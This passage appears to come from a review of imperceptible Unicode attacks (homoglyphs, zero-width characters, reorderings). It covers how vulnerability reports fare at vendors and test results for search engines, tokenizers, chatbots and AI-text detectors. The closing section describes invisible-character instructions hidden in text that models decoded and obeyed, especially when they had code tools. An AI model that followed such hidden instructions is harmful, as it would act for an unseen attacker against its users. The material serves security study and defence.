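The group also pushed harder on the Trojan Source disclosure. It agreed a publication date with the recipients, sought help from a US coordination centre and obtained official vulnerability numbers, which clearly increased attention. It persisted when companies dismissed its reports, and two of the five that paid had at first refused. Boucher describes no comparable campaign for the language models. This difference alone might account for much of the gap, so the comparison is weak evidence that machine-learning companies care less about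 security.

A study from another industry also suggests that private messages can achieve little. *Exposure and remediation in the French maritime sector* (2026) examined security flaws at 129 organisations, and the researchers sent reports covering 40 of the organisations. Eight months later, about half of the serious flaws were gone, and the rate was the same whether or not an organisation had received a report. AI companies differ from shipping firms, but they may have found a few emails to contacts just as easy to ignore.

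### Would a report fare better now?

The group was probably right to doubt that bug bounties would cover its findings in 2021. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of security flaws. They found only five whose policies had mentioned AI before 2023, and the earliest, Tripadvisor's in 2018, excluded it. Most of the changes came later, and at least 20 companies updated their policies on AI in 2024.

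As of August 2025, 36% of the 264 vendors had no public channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI in their policies. Five policies mentioned adversarial examples, the category that includes imperceptible perturbations, and four of those accepted them. A vendor may still fix AI flaws that its policy does not mention, as Cursor, which makes a code editor, has done.

The companies whose models the Cambridge group attacked do better. Piao and colleagues class Google, Microsoft, Meta (formerly Facebook) and Hugging Face among the nine vendors that actively support AI reports. Microsoft's policy describes adversarial perturbations as inputs that cause "a deterministic, but highly unexpected output from the model", which closely fits a mistranslation caused by a hidden character.

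A report could still fail if the researcher cannot show a security impact. Vendors readily accept reports of flaws that expose another customer's data, but they often exclude harmful or false output, and a wrong translation may look more like the latter. OpenAI, for example, says that model safety issues do not suit bug bounties because they are not flaws "that can be fixed directly". That is a reasonable objection to paying for every false statement a chatbot makes, but a poor reason to reject reports about invisible characters or stored backspaces, which a developer can usually filter out without changing the model.

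## Do search engines and newer language models have the same weakness?

A search engine matches the words in a query with the words on a page, so it can fail when two words look the same but are encoded differently. In *Boosting Big Brother*, Boucher and colleagues tested this on Google, Bing and Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine that organisations run on their own data.

In one hypothetical attack, someone promotes an unproven drug by building several websites that praise it, altering its name in the same way on every page, and posting the altered name on social media. Anyone who copies that name into a search engine finds the attacker's pages, because no other pages contain that exact string. The attack affects only people who copy and paste the name or click on a ready-made search link, since typing the name gives normal results.

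### Hiding and surfacing

Suppose a page and a copy of a search query contain the same alteration. Hiding succeeds if the page is not in the first ten results for the original query, so people who search normally do not see it. Surfacing succeeds if the page is in the first ten results for the altered query, so people who paste that query do see it.

The group copied Simple Wikipedia, an edition in basic English that then had 224,219 articles. It kept one unaltered version of each article and made seven with changes throughout the text. Elasticsearch could index all of them directly. For Google and Bing, the group had to put the pages on a public website and wait, so it used 100 random articles. Google had still not indexed every page after a year, and Bing indexed fewer.

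The table shows how much more often a normal query missed the altered page than the unaltered one, in percentage points.

| Change | Google | Bing | Elasticsearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 1 | 98 | 99 |
| Zero-width joiner | 2 | 98 | 99 |
| Homoglyphs | 100 | 98 | 99 |
| Reordering | 100 | 77 | 99 |
| Deletion (two versions) | 100 and 96 | 58 and 69 | 99 and 99 |

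Google evidently ignored the zero-width joiner and non-joiner. Boucher and colleagues call this an existing mitigation, but it may have had nothing to do with security. Some languages use both characters inside words, so a search engine has to match spellings with and without them. The zero-width space, by contrast, separates words.

On Google, pages with homoglyphs or reorderings appeared for the matching altered query 58 and 59 points more often, respectively, than unaltered pages did for a normal query. That comparison overstates the attack's success, because Google seemed to treat the unaltered, joiner and non-joiner versions as duplicates and show only one of them. On Bing, only pages with reorderings appeared more often than unaltered pages, by 2 points. On Elasticsearch, pages with any change except the zero-width space appeared as reliably as unaltered pages. The researchers infer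 that Elasticsearch ignores the zero-width space in queries. It may instead split words at that character, which would reduce each query to single letters that match almost any page.

The test of whether planted pages would surface searched only the group's own site. For the open web, the group added random changes to 100 questions and counted how many of the usual results disappeared. Nine reorderings per question displaced 99% of Google's results and 98% of Bing's. The replacements came mostly from ordinary sites such as Wikipedia and ResearchGate, and some were badly converted documents whose text was broken into separate letters. A planted page would probably reach the top of the results for a rare enough string, but nobody tested this on the open web, so the experiments do not show the whole attack working.

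### Chatbots and other tools in 2023

The group also gave the altered article titles to two chatbots that searched the web, Bing's GPT-4 chatbot and Google's Bard. Reorderings changed every source that either chatbot cited, and homoglyphs changed 93% of Bing's sources and all of Bard's. Invisible characters changed only 18% to 27% of Bing's sources and 23% to 37% of Bard's.

Bing's chatbot therefore coped with invisible characters much better than Bing's search engine did. GPT-4 probably recognised most of the titles and searched for a clean version. The test was also harsh, because a title alone gives a model no surrounding sentence to help it guess an altered word. Both products have changed a lot since, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

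Tools without a large chatbot behind them did worse. Three open-source news summarisers wrote summaries of the altered articles that scored below 20 out of 100 on BLEU against their summaries of the originals. Grammarly's plagiarism checker missed all 50 copied quotations under every kind of change tested.

### What replaced the unknown token?

Some of the damage in the 2022 experiments came from unknown tokens, which don't record which character they replaced. According to *Beyond Perplexity* (Moon, Oba and colleagues, 2026), most popular large language models now avoid unknown tokens through byte fallback. Their vocabularies include a token for each of the 256 possible bytes, and the tokenizer represents any character that lacks its own token as its UTF-8 bytes. In the paper's example, the Chinese character 中 ("middle") becomes three tokens, one each for the bytes E4, B8 and AD.

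Other tokenizers start with single bytes and repeatedly merge the pairs that occur together most often in the training text. *BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (2026) lists OpenAI's o200k_base and the tokenizers of Llama 3 and Mistral among them. A letter in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, takes three bytes, so it becomes three tokens if the training text contained too little Hindi for the tokenizer to learn to merge them.

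The characters in an imperceptible attack work the same way. The Cyrillic "а" takes two bytes and the zero-width space takes three, and each reaches the model as a single token or a short series of bytes. This keeps the characters distinct, whereas an unknown token makes all characters missing from the vocabulary look alike to the model. A model can then learn that a Cyrillic "а" inside an English word stands for the Latin letter, or that a zero-width space means nothing, but it needs examples to do so.

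*TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the tokenizer matters. It trained 14 small models with the same design, data and starting values but different tokenizers, then tested them on easy questions altered in various ways. One category of alterations, "noise", combined homoglyphs with typos, spacing errors and scanning errors. On these questions, the models lost an average of 15% of their accuracy in English and 21% in other languages. The model that read raw bytes lost 14% and 18%, while the model that used the tokenizer from mBERT, an older model that still has an unknown token, lost 18% and 22%.

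The difference is modest, which fits Boucher's view that removing the unknown token is not enough. But the category mixes visible and invisible changes, so it is only a rough guide to imperceptible attacks. The researchers also trained models with 300 million, 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, all using the same tokenizer. Size barely affected resistance to most alterations, but noise was an exception, which fits the idea that models can learn to read noisy text.

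### How well do large models read through invisible characters?

In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to stop people from pasting online exam questions into chatbots. They inserted one, two or three invisible characters after every visible one, chosen at random from a set of 256. A 200-character question gained between 200 and 600 invisible characters, compared with at most five in the main experiments of "Bad Characters". The table gives the models' accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems. "Thinking" means the model reasoned at length before it answered.

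| Model | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

DeepSeek-Reasoner also did well on 100 programming problems from Luogu, a Chinese contest site. Its score fell from 60.8 to 52.6 with one invisible character after each visible one, and to 40.8 with three. So the best models were surprisingly robust, but Llama almost stopped working.

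Invisible characters break words into letters and add meaningless tokens. To separate the two effects, the researchers gave models the problems split into single letters, with no invisible characters inserted. Llama 3.1 70B still scored 88.3%, and Qwen3-32B fell only from 95.6% to 93.0%. Llama's drop to 10% therefore came mostly from the extra tokens. A fragment misled the small translator that turned "father" into "fat", but large models seem to put fragments back together quite easily.

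Models sometimes wrote out a clean copy of the altered problem before solving it. Qwen3-30B without thinking mode attempted this in 67.3% of its answers, and Llama in only 5%. Adding one worked example of the rewriting to the prompt raised Qwen's accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8% and Llama's from 10.0% to 50.8%. Llama could evidently read much more of the altered text than it did by default.

Zhuo and colleagues think that models also filter the noise internally, giving visible characters more and more weight from layer to layer. They call this implicit denoising. Some of the model's attention components did focus mainly on visible characters, and the models wrote their clean copies in whole words, not letter by letter. Qwen's accuracy also fell sharply when the researchers put irrelevant text in front of the problem, whereas they argue that a fixed rule, such as skipping every second character,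 would work equally well at any length. That argument is weak because a model following such a rule could lose its place in a long text. The attention patterns fit their explanation better, but they do not prove that the model relies on those components.

Memorisation may also have helped. GSM8K has been public since 2021, and a model trained on a problem can identify it from only part of the text.

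### When models guess wrong

In *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (Alexander, Juneja and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT and Gemini seemed to draw on memory when answering a well-known textbook question. They could answer it even after homoglyphs had replaced nearly every character and made it hard for people to read. When the researchers instead deleted the word "rational" from the question, the models answered as if it were still there.

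The researchers then exploited this habit by changing a detail of a familiar question and writing the new detail with a lookalike character. One classic puzzle starts with an 8-gallon jug of water. Readers of the altered version saw a 6, but Gemini solved the puzzle for 8 gallons. With this method, the researchers got wrong answers to all 69 of their questions from both ChatGPT and Gemini, altering an average of about three characters per question.

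The perfect success rate is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers kept trying until the model failed. This took up to five attempts with ChatGPT and 12 with Gemini, although the average was below two for both. The models sometimes got questions wrong even when no characters had been replaced with homoglyphs. The paper does not name the model versions, and the researchers tested Claude on only a few questions. In one case ChatGPT told the user that some symbols had apparently not displayed correctly, a useful warning for a careful reader.

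The jug puzzle still shows a limit of guessing from context. A model can restore an altered "father" from the rest of the sentence, but it cannot restore an account number that way, because the other words don't indicate what the number should be. Better guessing is therefore least likely to fix attacks like the reordered bank transfer. Zhuo, Alexander and their colleagues did not test reorderings, so there is the least evidence about how newer models handle the attack that may pose the greatest risk.

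Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024), in *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, tested all four kinds of change on older models: two versions of GPT-3.5 and one of GPT-4o. They gave each model pieces of JavaScript, each with a description, and asked whether the two matched. The expected answer was always yes. All three models answered yes every time when the code was unaltered. On altered code, the GPT-3.5 models answered yes in 19% to 71% of cases, depending on the version and the kind of change. GPT-4o answered yes in at most 15 of 1,500 cases for each kind.

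GPT-4o looks far worse, but Wen and colleagues suggest that it may have noticed the odd characters and rejected the code on purpose. They attribute this to built-in guardrails, but the model's one-word answers provide no direct evidence of that. "No" may also have been the correct answer, since code with reversed or replaced letters often will not run. The experiment scored answers against the displayed code, although someone checking code for safety needs to know about the stored code.

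The closest test of newer models is *SinoGlyphBench* (2026), which measures how well they moderate Chinese text with altered characters. When symbols from other scripts replaced parts of the text, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 67.8% to between 54.8% and 61.8%, depending on the version of the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 55.4% to between 48.4% and 51.0%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed within two points of its normal 68.2%. These changes are visible, so the results are weak evidence about invisible characters, but they show that leading models from 2026 still differ in how well they read altered text.

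### Detectors of machine-written text

Detectors of machine-written text are usually much smaller than chatbots, and some remain easy to fool. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) repeated the homoglyph attack of Wolff and Wolff on a newer detector built on RoBERTa. Replacing 5% of the characters made the detector miss 13% of machine-written texts. Replacing 20% lowered the detection rate from 100% to 59%, and replacing more made almost no difference.

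The attack did much less damage than in 2020, when Wolff and Wolff reduced the detection rate to below 1%. This may be because the newer detector was more likely to label any text as machine-written, since it also gave that label to 76.3% of formal human texts. Creanga and Dinu's main experiments used only this detector and only English text.

The RoBERTa detector's failures on homoglyphs have been attributed partly to unknown tokens, but RoBERTa uses the same byte-based tokenizer as GPT-2 and should not need them. The homoglyphs more likely reached the detector as rare tokens. If so, a model can have this weakness even when its tokenizer preserves the identity of every character.

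The right kind of text cleaning worked well. NFKC, a standard Unicode procedure, converts stylised letters to plain ones, and it greatly helped one of the tokenizers in *TokSuite* handle them. It does not convert Cyrillic letters to Latin ones, so it had no effect on this attack. When Creanga and Dinu used a table of common lookalikes instead, the share of texts that escaped fell from 41% to 2%.

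Some detectors resist character changes without this step. In *DetectRL-X*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 12 detectors in eight languages on text with inserted, replaced and deleted characters, including zero-width ones. Two trained detectors built on multilingual models kept F1 scores, which reflect both missed and false detections, of about 98 out of 100. The score for Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is, fell from 75.9 to 45.6. These scores pool all the character changes, so they do not show how the detectors handle invisible characters alone.

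### Hidden text that a model obeys

In all these attacks, the extra characters are noise that stops a model from reading the visible text. Invisible characters can also spell out a message, such as an instruction in a web page or email that a person can't see but a model may follow. This attack depends on the model interpreting the hidden text correctly, so progress that protects against noise could make hidden messages more dangerous.

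*Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested GPT-5.2, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model received trivia questions with a hidden instruction to give a different answer. In some runs the model had a tool for running Python code, and in some it received hints about the hidden text. Graves graded 8,308 outputs and counted how often the model gave only the hidden answer.

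| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |

The tool made such a difference because it let the models write a short program to decode the message instead of recognising it directly. GPT-5.2 obeyed far more often than the weaker GPT-4o-mini, as one would expect if the attack depends on a model's ability. But Claude Sonnet 4 obeyed more often than the larger Claude Opus 4, so ability is not the only factor.

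These averages overstate the danger from an ordinary web page, because most of the runs included hints, which an attacker who controls only the page cannot add to the model's instructions. With neither hints nor the tool, no model obeyed more than 1.1% of the time. With the tool alone, the rate ranged from zero to 11%, and with both it reached 98% to 100% in the worst cases. The hidden instructions were also harmless, and a model that gives a wrong trivia answer might still refuse to send someone's files to a stranger. But many AI agents can already run code, and even a success rate of a few per cent would be worthwhile for an attacker if thousands of agents read the page.
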